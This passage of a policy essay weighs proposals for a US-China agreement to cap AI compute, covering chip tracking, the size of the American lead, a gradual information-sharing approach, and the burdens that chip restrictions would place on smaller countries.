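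Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. It is less reassuring to smaller countries, which would have to trust the two governments that already have the most power over AI.

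Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the United States could perhaps also regulate its own companies without an agreement with China, at least for a while, if export controls preserved its lead and strong security kept its models from being stolen. But Finke puts the American lead at only about seven months, so the United States could not slow down for long before China caught up.

Since neither government is ready for a cap, Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach. The United States and China would first share information and warn each other about large training runs, much as they have begun to do with incidents, and negotiate limits later. This is politically easier, and the early steps create no problem with countries outside the agreement because they limit nothing. But those countries would keep buying chips and improving their methods in the meantime.

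Barnett proposes restricting the spread of chips now, before anyone agrees to a cap. He would have governments track existing chips, sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer those buyers access over the internet instead. Chip-making equipment would go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He considers the immediate drawbacks fairly small, and they may be for the United States and China. But other countries would face new restrictions while the two leading countries kept building. That would give the other countries that could afford it a reason to develop their own chips.
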